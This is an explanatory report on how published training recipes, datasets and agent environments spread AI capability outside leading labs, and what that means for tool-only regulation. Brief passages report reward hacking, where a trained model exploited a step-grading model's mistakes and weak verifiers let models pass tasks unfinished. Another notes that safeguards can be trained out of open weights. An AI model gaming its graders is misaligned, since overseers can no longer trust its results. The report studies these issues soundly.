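# Published training recipes, datasets and agent environments: how AI capability spreads without model weights

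## What controls on model weights leave public

An AI model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, often hundreds of billions of them. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, copy it or train it further. Efforts to limit who can use powerful AI have therefore focused on weights. Laboratories guard them against theft, and governments debate whether developers may post them for download. But companies and universities publish much other material, including papers on how they trained a model, the text they trained it on, examples of its reasoning, and the practice tasks that taught it to use a computer. Outsiders, meaning people without access to a leading laboratory's weights, staff or internal documents, can use this material to build capable models of their own.

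How much an outsider can do with the published material matters most to proposals that would allow AI tools while keeping AI agents rare. An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, for instance by running a command, reading the result and deciding what to try next.

### Tool-only regimes

A tool-only regime permits AI tools and narrow systems and forbids, or tightly limits, general autonomous agents. The fullest proposal is *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), which would reserve the strictest liability and licensing for systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and expert-level intelligence, leaving room for "Tool AI" that lacks at least one of the three. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that such rules could permit, a "Scientist AI" that explains data and estimates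 probabilities without pursuing goals. It could also vet the actions an agent proposes.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill by Sanders and Casar before the US Congress, would outlaw systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would leave many weaker agents legal. According to a critical article, Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill would also bar anyone from possessing a system with any of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the capacity to automate AI research. On that wording, possessing the weights of such a system could be an offence, but publishing a paper on how to train it would not obviously be one.

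The argument for withholding agent weights is that their release can't be undone. Khawam notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that a company can restrict or switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but loses that control once it publishes the weights. Users can then train away the safeguards. Aguirre wants regulators to assume that somebody will strip any removable guardrail from a widely available model, and that even secret models will spread unless their security is very good. He mainly proposes capping computing power, because hardware is scarce and easy to count, while software crosses borders with little difficulty. Training methods can spread across borders as easily as software.

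Published research also complicates tool-only rules, because a general model that only answers questions can become an agent after some extra training. Aguirre's exemption for "passive" systems covers only those that stay very limited in their ability to act "even under modest modification", and what counts as modest depends partly on what is public. A research team might otherwise need many failed experiments to convert a model, but the work may be much easier once somebody has published the method, data and code.

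Capable open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are already available as starting points. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, all Chinese, among the most capable. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute put the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capability.

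### How an agent is made

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries, describes AI development as a sequence of stages, each with its own needs for data, labour and computing power. An agent that fixes software bugs can illustrate these stages.

Pretraining comes first and costs the most. Developers collect a vast amount of text, remove duplicates and harmful material, and train a neural network to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Training adjusts the weights to lower −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), which is large when the model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue a half-written program but will not reliably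 follow a request to fix one.

Many developers then add a mid-training stage. It belongs with pretraining because the objective stays the same, but the data includes less ordinary web text and more mathematics, code and long documents. Developers often use this stage to increase the amount of text a model can handle at once. For the repair agent, this is a natural stage to add whole code repositories with their change histories.

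In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good work. An example may be a question and its answer, a reasoning trace (the step-by-step text a model writes before answering), or a trajectory (the full record of an agent's attempt at a task, including each command and what the computer returned). The loss is the same as before, though developers usually compute it only on the parts the model should learn to write. People can write the examples, but increasingly a stronger model does. Training a student model on a teacher's outputs is called distillation. It can be very cheap. Bengio and colleagues cite a cost of about $10,000 for fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3 on outputs of R1, the same company's reasoning model. That sum excludes pretraining, and DeepSeek already owned both models.

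In reinforcement learning, a model learns by practice rather than by imitating examples. It practices in an environment, which consists of a task, a sandbox, tools and a verifier that scores the result. An agent learning to repair code, for example, might receive a program with a known fault, a command line, and a set of tests that pass only when the fault is gone. It makes many attempts, and the training algorithm makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to supply a worked solution, so a model can learn things from a published environment that the environment's maker never wrote down.

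The last component is the harness, the software that passes observations to the model and carries out its commands. It doesn't change the model's weights, but without it the repair agent could only describe a fix, not apply it.

At every stage of training, a developer can publish something that saves outsiders work. The training recipe is the written account of how the pieces fit together: the order of the stages, the data mixtures, the algorithms and the settings.

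| Stage | What a developer can publish | What it spares an outsider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | Text corpus, filtering code, training code, settings, base-model weights | Collecting and cleaning text, and trial runs to find good settings; with the weights, the whole stage |
| Mid-training | Data mixture, schedule for introducing it, intermediate weights | Experiments on which data to add late, and how much |
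| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts, answers, reasoning traces, trajectories, fine-tuned weights | Paying people or running a teacher model to write examples |
| Reinforcement learning | Environments, verifiers, algorithm code, settings, final weights | Building tasks and graders, and diagnosing failed runs |
| Harness | Source code, tool definitions, standing instructions to the model | Engineering the link between model and computer |

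In *Untangling AI Openness*, the legal scholars Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma divide an AI system into eight components, each of which can be more or less open: computing power, data, source code, weights, system prompts, operational controls and records, applications, and human labour. They criticise policymakers for focusing mostly on weights, and cite a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration that dealt almost entirely with the risks of releasing them. A developer can also publish data, code and prompts for anyone to copy, but cannot publish computing power or the labour of experienced engineers.

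### How GPT-3 spread

Computing power and experienced people were also the main obstacles in the most detailed historical study of how a language model spread, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which Ben Cottier wrote for Rethink Priorities in late 2022. Cottier examined nine models, centred on GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI described in May 2020 without releasing its weights. He defines diffusion as someone acquiring an existing product of AI research, whether a model, a dataset, code or an idea.

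AI capability can spread in several ways. In open publication, the makers release what they made. In replication, someone trains a model of identical design from scratch and gets within 2% of the original on the same tests. In incremental research, someone changes an existing method slightly and ends with something as good or better. Two groups may also reach the same result independently, which Cottier calls multiple discovery. Neither group influences the other, but their shared result shows what would have happened anyway. Capability can also spread through theft, leaks and extortion, which Cottier left out of the case studies because they did not seem to have mattered up to then.

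DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, though it published nothing about Gopher for another year. No declared attempt to replicate GPT-3 succeeded until Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after the paper. EleutherAI, a volunteer collective, had tried earlier and fallen short. In the meantime, comparable models came mostly from incremental research. Cottier counted nine that companies, sometimes with universities or state bodies, built by modifying known methods.

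Computing power was the largest barrier. Cottier estimated that an average project of this kind spent 16 times as much on it as on salaries, with a 90% interval from 3 to 81. Expertise was the second-largest barrier, and more of either could partly make up for less of the other. Only the top three to seven laboratories had the skill and hardware to replicate GPT-3 with about $2 million for computing. With about $10 million, roughly four people with two years of relevant experience between them could do it, because the budget would cover their mistakes. Data and algorithmic ideas delayed nobody for long, since data was comparatively cheap and most of the ideas had been published.

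The price also fell quickly. Cottier estimated the total computing cost, including failed runs, at $49 million for GPT-3 and $6 million for OPT-175B. Better chips account for part of the drop, and published insights and free training software had also made the engineering easier. Cottier calls this a "diffusion cascade", in which the release of datasets, smaller models, tools and method details speeds the spread of a large model whose own weights remain secret.

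These are one researcher's estimates from a small set of similar models, and many of the ranges span a factor of ten. Conditions have also changed since the period studied. GPT-3 predicted text, so the traces and environments now used to train agents played no part in its spread. In 2020, outsiders who wanted a model of that quality had to pay for pretraining because none was available to download. Cottier predicted that if computing costs became less prohibitive while the best models stayed closed, publication practices and security around algorithmic ideas would matter more than they did in 2022. Open-weight models have brought something close to that situation, since anyone who downloads one doesn't have to pay for its pretraining.

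### Two senses of "without weights"

Claims that outsiders can rebuild agents "without weights" conflate two things. The first is rebuilding an agent without the leading laboratories' weights. For example, a small company could download Qwen3.8, fine-tune it on trajectories generated by Kimi K3, train it further in public environments and attach a free harness, all without using anything secret. The finished agent would still depend on the weights of both Qwen3.8, the starting model, and Kimi K3, the teacher.

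A builder can also recreate an agent without anyone else's weights, but must then pretrain a model on text, which takes a corpus and a great deal of computing power, and obtain fine-tuning examples without using an existing model to generate them. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues. Less capable systems cost less, and a few groups have published everything needed to retrain one, including the corpus. Some of the published data may be another model's output, in which case the new agent still depends indirectly on that model's weights.

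Most published recipes for agents start from a downloadable model and use other downloadable models as teachers. Adapting existing weights this way is routine, but that doesn't show that training a capable model without them is easy. If controls stopped new releases of weights tomorrow, copies of the existing ones would remain on private machines, and their owners could do more with them each time published methods improved. If those copies also disappeared, outsiders would again face the barriers that Cottier found to reproducing GPT-3, though with cheaper chips and better instructions.

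Aguirre's plan already accounts for models' dependence on earlier ones. A fine-tuned model's computing total would include the pretraining of its starting model, and a distilled model's total would include the training of its teacher. A distilled model that cost a few thousand dollars to train could therefore be close to the legal cap. The rule works for developers who file reports, but less well for a group that downloads the files it needs without telling anyone.

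### Counterfactual contribution

The useful measure of a publication is its counterfactual contribution, which is how much more outsiders can do by a given date and on a given budget than they could have done without it. Evidence of use is not enough to establish this contribution, because outsiders may use a publication without needing it.

Suppose five engineers want to build an agent that can fix half the bugs in a given set of programs, and a laboratory publishes its recipe and environments on 1 January. Using these, the engineers finish in four months and spend $300,000. Alone, they would have needed nine months and $800,000, mostly because of failed training runs. The publication therefore saves them five months and $500,000. But if a second laboratory was going to publish an equivalent recipe on 1 March anyway, the engineers could have waited for it and finished after six months for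 the same $300,000. In that case, the first publication saves them two months and no money.

The recipe's contribution also depends on the engineers' budget. If they have only $400,000 and no second laboratory is expected, they can build the agent only with the recipe, so the recipe's contribution is the whole agent. If they have $100,000, they can't build the agent even with the recipe, so the recipe contributes nothing.

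Cottier's work for Rethink Priorities gives figures for how much published training details help other developers. EleutherAI saved about a month by copying the training settings that OpenAI had printed in the GPT-3 paper. Publishing all such settings saves around 8% of the computing cost of a replication, or roughly half a million dollars on a project the size of OPT-175B. The lack of free training code delayed EleutherAI by two months but Meta by only two weeks, probably because Meta had more staff and money to make up for it. Cottier guessed that without OpenAI's papers, another developer would have discovered the central idea that larger models trained on more text become predictably better, or built a model as capable as GPT-3, in about six months, with a range from one month to eighteen. Everyone else would have benefited only if that developer had also published its discovery.

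## Published training recipes and technical reports

The settings that EleutherAI copied from the GPT-3 paper were for pretraining, whereas recipes for agents mostly cover post-training, the stages after pretraining. Some are company reports that explain a method but omit the numbers and the data. Others come from universities and nonprofits that publish every setting, task and script. Most recipes of both kinds use some version of the reinforcement learning that DeepSeek made famous with R1.

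### What DeepSeek disclosed

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to write long reasoning traces, and explained its training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). OpenAI had already shown with its o1 models that long reasoning raised scores in mathematics and programming, but kept the training method secret. R1 roughly matched o1 in mathematics and competitive programming.

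DeepSeek first tried applying reinforcement learning directly to its base model, V3-Base, without fine-tuning it on worked examples beforehand. The model was given questions with checkable answers and earned one reward for a correct final answer and another for placing its reasoning between the right markers. Over thousands of updates, its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its reasoning traces grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, but they were hard to read and switched between languages.

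DeepSeek trained the released model with the same reinforcement learning, but added other stages before and after it. It first fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand readable traces, then ran reinforcement learning with a small extra reward for staying in one language. It used the resulting model to generate new answers and kept the correct ones, which gave it about 600,000 reasoning examples. It added 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks, then went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on all 800,000. A second round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness.

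DeepSeek also described two methods that failed. Grading each step of the reasoning with a separate model led the trained model to exploit the grader's mistakes. Tree search, which had worked for Go, failed because a text has far more possible continuations than a Go position. A small team that reads this can skip these two expensive experiments or leave them until last.

The method sections of the original report contain no learning rate, batch size or training questions. According to OSAI Index's *DeepSeek R1*, an entry in a public register of model openness, DeepSeek documented neither its pretraining data nor its post-training data. An expanded version of the report later supplied some of the missing information. DeepSeek had used 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 bug-fixing tasks, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles for reinforcement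 learning. The company also explained how it made test cases for contest problems whose official tests were not public.

R1 was a weak agent. It fixed 49.2% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software projects, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek's ordinary chat model. DeepSeek attributed the modest gain to having very little reinforcement learning data for software engineering.

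### Group-relative policy optimization

The reinforcement learning algorithm behind R1 was already public. DeepSeek had introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, in a 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, typically as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an attempt is likely to go. GRPO saves that expense by making several attempts at the same task and comparing them with one another. A round of training goes like this:

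1. The model makes G attempts at a task.
2. A verifier gives each attempt i a reward rᵢ, for example 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. The training program computes each attempt's advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / std, where mean and std are the average and standard deviation of the G rewards.
4. The program changes the weights so that attempts with positive advantages become more likely and attempts with negative advantages become less likely.

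The change in step 4 has to be small, because a large one can wreck the model. Let ρᵢ be the probability of attempt i under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. The program maximises the average over the group of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1−ε, 1+ε)Aᵢ) − β·D_KL.

The clip function keeps ρᵢ between 1−ε and 1+ε, so once an attempt's probability has moved that far in the desired direction, moving it further doesn't increase the objective. D_KL measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting.

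Suppose an agent makes eight attempts to repair a program and two of them pass the tests. The mean reward is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above the mean and each failure is 0.25 below it. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation, √(0.25 × 0.75) or about 0.433, gives advantages of about +1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure.

| Successes out of 8 | Before division: success / failure | After division: success / failure |
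| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – / 0 | – / 0 |
| 1 | +0.875 / −0.125 | +2.65 / −0.38 |
| 2 | +0.75 / −0.25 | +1.73 / −0.58 |
| 4 | +0.50 / −0.50 | +1.00 / −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.125 / −0.875 | +0.38 / −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 / – | 0 / – |

If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (Strictly, the formula gives 0/0, so programs add a tiny number to the denominator or skip the task.) These attempts use as much computing time as any others, but the model learns nothing from them. A task is therefore useful only while the model solves it in some attempts but not all, and a set of tasks that suits one model may be too hard for a weaker one and too easy for a stronger one.

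Making more attempts per task helps with hard tasks. A model that solves a task 5% of the time has a 34% chance of at least one success in 8 attempts, but an 81% chance in 32.

GRPO gives the same advantage to everything the model wrote in an attempt. If an agent issues 39 sensible commands and ruins its work with the 40th, the update makes all 40 less likely. Sensible commands also appear in successful attempts, so the errors mostly cancel out, but only over many attempts.

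### Reproducing R1

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, began releasing code for its public *Open R1* project within about two weeks of DeepSeek's report. It planned to reproduce the small models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, then repeat the reinforcement learning on a base model, and finally repeat the whole training sequence.

Hugging Face finished the distillation step on 26 May 2025. It collected 350,000 verified traces generated by R1 and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. The resulting model scored 52.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 51.3% for DeepSeek's own distilled model of that size, and 89.0% on MATH-500, another mathematics test, compared with 93.5% for DeepSeek's. The project has not marked the two reinforcement learning steps as complete. The distillation step depended on R1's outputs, and therefore on its weights, as well as on the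 report.

Other groups did get the reinforcement learning to work. In March 2025, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University released DAPO, a modified GRPO, with its code and data. They started from Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight base model that, according to DeepSeek, had scored 47% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning. In the DAPO team's runs, the model scored only about 30% with plain GRPO and 50% after four changes to the method. One change was to discard any task on which the attempts all succeeded or all failed, and to keep sampling until the batch was full. On that evidence, the details missing from DeepSeek's report accounted for roughly 17 points, and a well-equipped team needed about two months to make up for them.

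DeepSeek's R1 report probably made less difference than its fame suggests. In the same month, another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, reported similar results with its Kimi k1.5 model, which it had trained by rewarding final answers, without tree search or step-by-step grading. If DeepSeek had kept its report private, outsiders would still have learned in January 2025 that the approach worked. But they wouldn't have had R1's weights, and the same Qwen2.5-32B scored 72.6% on AIME 2024 after distillation from R1, well above what reinforcement learning alone had achieved.

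### Tmax, a recipe for command-line agents

R1's training tasks mostly end after one answer, whereas an agent's attempt at a task consists of many commands, with the computer's replies in between. *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives a full recipe for training small models to work this way at a command line. The team, from the nonprofit institute Ai2 and the University of Washington, released a first version in June 2026 and a revised one in November. Ai2 has put online the tasks, the fine-tuning data, the trained models, intermediate checkpoints and a record of the attempts made during training.

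Ivison and colleagues give a reward only at the end of an attempt, when a verifier checks the state of the sandbox.

The team used a language model to write the tasks, and chose the elements of each task at random to keep them varied. Each task combines a field such as security or data science, three to five specific skills, a programming language, a difficulty level and a persona, such as someone responding to a system failure at 3 a.m. Some tasks come with an image, an audio file or a compiled program that the agent must examine with ordinary command-line tools. The lists of fields and skills came from Nemotron-Terminal, an earlier Nvidia project.

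For the November version, Ivison and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol inspect the original 14,601 tasks, and it judged only 7.7% free of problems. In 76% the verifier was too weak, so a model could pass without finishing the work, and in 11% the answer was in the sandbox. The team had GPT 5.6 Sol repair what it could and kept 13,565 tasks. The 9-billion-parameter model scored 65.6% on Terminal-Bench Lite, an easier test of command-line work, after training on the repaired tasks, compared with 59.8% after training on the unrepaired ones.

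An outsider may not need a closed model for any of this. In a separate experiment, Ivison and colleagues used Qwen 3.5 9B, the same model they were training, to write, inspect and repair 3,100 tasks. Training on these tasks raised its score on the same test from 49.4% to 62.0%. They suggest that writing a problem can be easier than solving it, as with a sudoku. They ran this experiment with only one model.

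For the weight updates, the team chose DPPO, a relative of GRPO that another group had published in February 2026. GRPO limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, commonly to between 0.8 and 1.2, while DPPO limits the difference between the two. If an update raises a rare token's probability from 0.01 to 0.03, the ratio is 3, so GRPO stops learning from that token although its probability has moved by only 0.02. If a more common token falls from 0.90 to 0.75, the ratio is 0.83, so GRPO keeps it in the update although its probability has moved by 0.15. With Tmax's threshold of 0.1, DPPO keeps the rare token and drops the common one.

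Such differences arise even before an update, because the program that generates attempts and the program that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities. Tmax also trains on attempts up to four updates old. In early trials, DPPO was more stable than GRPO. The team also left out the division by the standard deviation, so with two successes in eight attempts, the advantages would stay at +0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure.

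The main published settings fit in a short table.

| Setting | Value | What it controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks per update | 8 | How many different problems shape each change to the weights |
| Attempts per task | 32 | The size of the group for computing advantages |
| Length of an attempt | 64 steps, 65,536 tokens | How long the agent may work |
| Time limit per command | 120 seconds | How long the sandbox waits before giving up |
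| Learning rate | 0.000001, constant | How far each update moves the weights |
| Updates | 500 | The length of the run |
| DPPO threshold | 0.1 | How much a token's probability may differ before it drops out |
| Drift penalty, β | 0 | No penalty for moving away from the starting model |

Ai2's *tmax 8b* lists 8 attempts per task, instead of 32, for a version built on the older Qwen 3 8B.

These numbers are quick to copy, but Ivison and colleagues had trouble finding a combination that worked. Training often collapsed after about 300 updates. They traced the problem partly to rounding errors in the model's last layer, which they fixed by computing that layer at higher precision. Groups of only eight attempts and unreliable sandboxes also contributed. With the sandbox software cleaned up, a run that would have collapsed at 300 updates could continue smoothly to 1,000.

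### What Tmax achieved and what it cost

Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests agents on 89 difficult command-line tasks. In June, Ai2's *TMax 9B* reported a score of 27.2% for the 9-billion-parameter model, up from 21.1% for its starting model, and 42.7% for the 27-billion-parameter version, up from 39.6%. The November revision reported 33.0% and 44.9%. Ivison and colleagues cite leaderboard scores of 29.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small closed model, and 53.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, though Anthropic has since released stronger models. Small gaps between these scores mean little because the harnesses differ.

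The larger model gained much less from the recipe, and its gain on the updated Terminal-Bench 2.1 was within the margin of error. The 9-billion-parameter model improved even on tasks outside its training. It went from 46.2% to 55.3% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 72.2% to 93.3% on AIME problems when it could use a terminal. Practice at the command line made a general model better at several kinds of work, which is a problem for a tool-only regime because a rule aimed at one narrow skill would miss much of the effect.

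Ivison and colleagues put the cost of sandboxes for one training run at about $3,150, not including processors. A run of 500 updates with 256 attempts each needs at least 128,000 attempts, and more once the program discards tasks from which the model learns nothing.

Developing the recipe cost more than reusing it would. The paper covers five trained models, two variants of the team's own data and comparisons with twelve other groups' datasets, which suggests at least nineteen reinforcement learning runs. If sandboxes cost $3,150 per run, the total would be about $60,000, not counting processors, early trials and runs that collapsed. This estimate is rough because some runs were probably shorter. Someone who trusts the published settings might need one or two runs.

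Within five months of the Tmax release, another group had used the recipe and published work that helped improve it. In August 2026, Yao, Pang and colleagues, in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, called the release "instrumental" to their work. Ivison and colleagues then used that paper's method of classifying faulty tasks in their November revision.

Still, builders had alternatives to Tmax by August 2026. Ivison and colleagues list two projects from that month that scored higher than Tmax on Terminal-Bench 2.0: CalibForge, at 47.6% with a 35-billion-parameter model, and Recursive Synthetic Terminal Tasks, at 49.3% with a 122-billion-parameter model. Both started from different models than Tmax did, which accounts for an unknown part of their scores. But without Tmax, outsiders would probably have had a comparable recipe about two months later. Tmax's contribution looks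 larger for builders with little hardware, because no other open recipe matched it below 10 billion parameters.

### Recipes from companies

Companies have also published agent recipes, on very different scales. In November 2025, researchers at the Chinese video company Kuaishou released Klear-AgentForge, which trains Qwen3-8B first on synthetic examples and then by reinforcement learning on tool use and coding. The same month, the American start-up Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-3, a model with 106 billion parameters, along with its training software and environments. The company trained it from a base model in Z.ai's GLM-4.5 family, using 512 GPUs for two months. If the GPUs ran continuously, they used about 740,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1.5 million at an assumed rate of $2 per GPU-hour.

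In September 2026, Mercor, a company that sells training data made by professionals, published *Training frontier knowledge work agents*, a practical guide to post-training an open-weight model for work in consulting, investment banking and corporate law. Mercor trained the model, Qwen3.5-397B (397 billion parameters), on 1,928 tasks written by experts. The model's success rate on APEX-Agents, Mercor's own test of 480 such tasks, rose from 16.1% to 27.3%.

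Most of the guide covers what to do before the expensive run. Mercor advises first running the untrained model on every task and reading the transcripts, because many failures come from faults in the harness. In its own setup, a slide-editing tool returned an empty result even when it had worked, and a PDF reader scrambled tables. Fixing such faults raised the average reward of a smaller, 35-billion-parameter model from 22.7% to 28.7% without any training. The next step is to train on just 32 tasks to check that the model can learn them, because a full run has no chance if it can't.

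Mercor also tested which published methods were worth using, and its blog post gave outsiders a direct comparison of three of them. It tried DPPO because of the Tmax results, and DPPO did about as well as the equivalent formula in Z.ai's report on GLM-5. Attempts ranged from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens, so averaging over all tokens let the longest attempts dominate. Mercor instead gave each task equal weight, as the DAPO team had specified, and gained 3.9 points.

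Mercor concluded that algorithms mattered less than data, since its best single change to the algorithm gained 3.9 points while training as a whole gained 10 to 12. Its figures don't establish this, because the 10 to 12 points came from data, algorithm and computing power together, and Mercor did not report a run with the same algorithm on other data. The company also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Its script, weights and test transcripts are public, but the 1,928 training tasks are its product, so anyone else has to buy them or write their own in the format it documents.

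### What the largest developers leave out

Large developers of open-weight models seem to publish algorithms and software more readily than the tasks they train on. Z.ai described GLM-5's update formula well enough for Mercor to use it, and has released slime, the software it used to train several GLM models. But slime's example of how to train a coding agent specifies only the format of the training tasks and includes none of them. In September 2026, researchers including members of Alibaba's Qwen team published Terminal-Universe, a method for turning public records of agents at work into new environments. They released no data with it, according to Ivison and colleagues.

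Nvidia has been more forthcoming about fine-tuning. Its Nemotron-Terminal project provided the list of skills that Tmax reused, models in three sizes, and a large collection of agent trajectories. Ivison and colleagues used about 238,000 of these trajectories. The largest model, at 32 billion parameters, scored 27.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Nvidia tested its tasks only through supervised fine-tuning and did not release environments for them, so outsiders could train a model to imitate the recorded attempts but could not use reinforcement learning on the same tasks.

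The trajectories were also less useful for stronger starting models. Ivison and colleagues fine-tuned two models on a mixture of mostly Nvidia data, which Nvidia had generated with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the teacher. On Terminal-Bench Lite, the older Qwen 3 8B rose from 7.3% to 16.4%, but Qwen 3.5 9B fell from 41.9% to 31.3%, probably because it was already better than the examples.

Missing tasks can stop a reproduction altogether. *Reproducing OSS Agentic-RL Recipes* is a research group's log of its attempts to rerun six public recipes, two of which worked well. With Endless Terminals, an earlier set of command-line tasks, the group used four GPUs to raise a 7-billion-parameter model's score from about 15% to 51% on tasks held back from training. Search-R1, which trains a model to look things up in a local collection of documents, gave steady gains at little cost.

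The other four went less smoothly. A customer-service recipe worked, but each update took 20 minutes because the simulated customer was a slow online model. For Echo, a follow-up to Endless Terminals, the group got the standard GRPO version to learn, but the version with Echo's own improvement crashed. In addition, 6,170 of the original 8,770 tasks were unpublished. The group gave up on a fifth recipe after repeated software failures. It never started slime's coding example because it lacked both the training tasks and the commercial sandbox service the example requires.

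## Public training environments for agents

Anyone who wants to follow slime's coding example first needs training tasks. A large public supply now exists for software work, much of it drawn from records that programmers put online for other reasons, such as bug fixes and help-forum answers.

### The parts of a repair task

Programmers on GitHub, a site that hosts public code, often fix a bug by opening a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers can review and merge. Many pull requests include tests that fail on the old code and pass on the new code. A developer can build a complete training environment from one such pull request.

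The agent starts in a container, an isolated, disposable copy of a computer system. The container holds a snapshot of the repository from just before the fix and the libraries the project needs, so the tests behave the same way each time. The agent receives a description of the bug, often the text of the original bug report, and tools such as a command line and a file editor. It doesn't see the tests that will grade it. When it finishes, the verifier adds those tests to the project and runs them. Tests that failed because of the bug should now pass, and the rest should still pass, which indicates that the agent fixed the bug without breaking anything else. The reward is usually 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

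The agent does not see the maintainers' fix, which the builder needs only to check that the task has a solution and that the tests accept it.

A developer can run such a task thousands of times, because a computer can restore the container to its starting state, run many copies at once and grade every attempt without human help. In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran 1,024 copies of their environments for each update to a model's weights. Their longest runs lasted 96 updates, which comes to about 98,000 attempts.

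A benchmark for agents has the same parts as a training environment. SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a set of repair tasks with containers and tests hidden from the model. A tester records the score, while a trainer uses it to adjust the model. For the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people from AI laboratories and companies that build environments. They found that customers use the same products for training, testing and generating examples for models to imitate. One interviewee said requests for training were 10 to 20 times as common as requests for benchmarks. So anyone who publishes a benchmark with its tests also publishes training material, which stays out of training only if developers choose not to use it.

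### Mining tasks from public code

*SWE-Next* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) found that few merged pull requests yield usable training tasks. It started with 3,971 public Python repositories and, for each merged pull request, ran the project's tests on the versions just before and just after the merge. It kept the pair only if at least one test began to pass and no test stopped passing. Of 102,582 pairs, 2,308 (2.2%) met both conditions. In 74.5% of the pairs the change didn't improve any test result, in 20.8% the tests didn't run properly, and in 2.5% the software didn't install. None of the 294 candidates from Black, a popular tool for formatting Python code, produced a usable task.

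The search took only 30 hours, partly because the team let versions of a project from the same three months share one set of installed libraries. This kept storage to 639 gigabytes, compared with an estimated 30.8 terabytes if every pair had its own installation. Fixes without a bug report are also usable, because a language model can write the bug description from the code changes and the failing tests.

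*SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026), from the cloud company Nebius, was a larger search, starting from 29.5 million pull requests. The team required tests and a linked bug report, and used an open-weight Qwen model to work out how to install each project. They released 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages, all with ready-made containers, and more than 120,000 further tasks with installation instructions and model-written descriptions.

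The public code could yield many more training environments. The Nebius team allowed one installation attempt per project, and about a fifth succeeded. In a trial on 103 projects, allowing ten attempts instead of one raised the success rate from 27% to 63%.

Running the installation model cost about $1,900, and building the containers took 26,400 machine-hours. At an assumed 20 cents per machine-hour, the total is roughly $7,200, or 22 cents per finished task, excluding salaries, storage, test runs and the models that screened the bug reports. The collection code is also public, so an outsider who lost access to the dataset could run the search again or use an older set such as SWE-smith, which has 50,000 tasks. Any one collection therefore probably adds little beyond what outsiders could get without it, and mostly saves them engineering time.

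Badertdinov and colleagues did not train a model on their tasks. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models to imitate about 3,700 successful attempts at their SWE-Next tasks by Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini. The smaller models improved greatly, though much of the improvement came from the models they imitated. To test the environments more fairly, the team had a single model produce 400 successful attempts in SWE-Next and 400 in an older set, R2E-Gym, and trained a smaller model on each. The model trained on SWE-Next attempts scored 8.2% on SWE-bench Verified and the one trained on R2E-Gym attempts scored 7.8%, a difference of two bugs in 500.

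### Environments that models write

A model can now write an entire environment, so builders no longer need a recorded bug fix for every task. In *SETA*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to produce 4,567 command-line environments from forum posts, data-science notebooks and lists of commands.

One task began as a Stack Overflow question about converting a line of text into a date in Java. Claude turned it into a small broken program that should read a list of ten events and report how many fell in each month. The program's two faults are that it expects dates in the wrong format and numbers the months from zero. Claude also wrote the instructions for building the container, the event list, a reference solution and the tests. The team accepted a task only if every test failed before any work and passed after the reference solution.

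Shen and colleagues gave partial credit during training. The reward was the share of tests passed, plus 0.2 for passing all of them, so an attempt that passed seven of eight tests earned 0.875 and one that passed all eight earned 1.2. The model learned from tasks whose attempts earned different rewards, and partial credit raised the share of these tasks from 49% to 86%.

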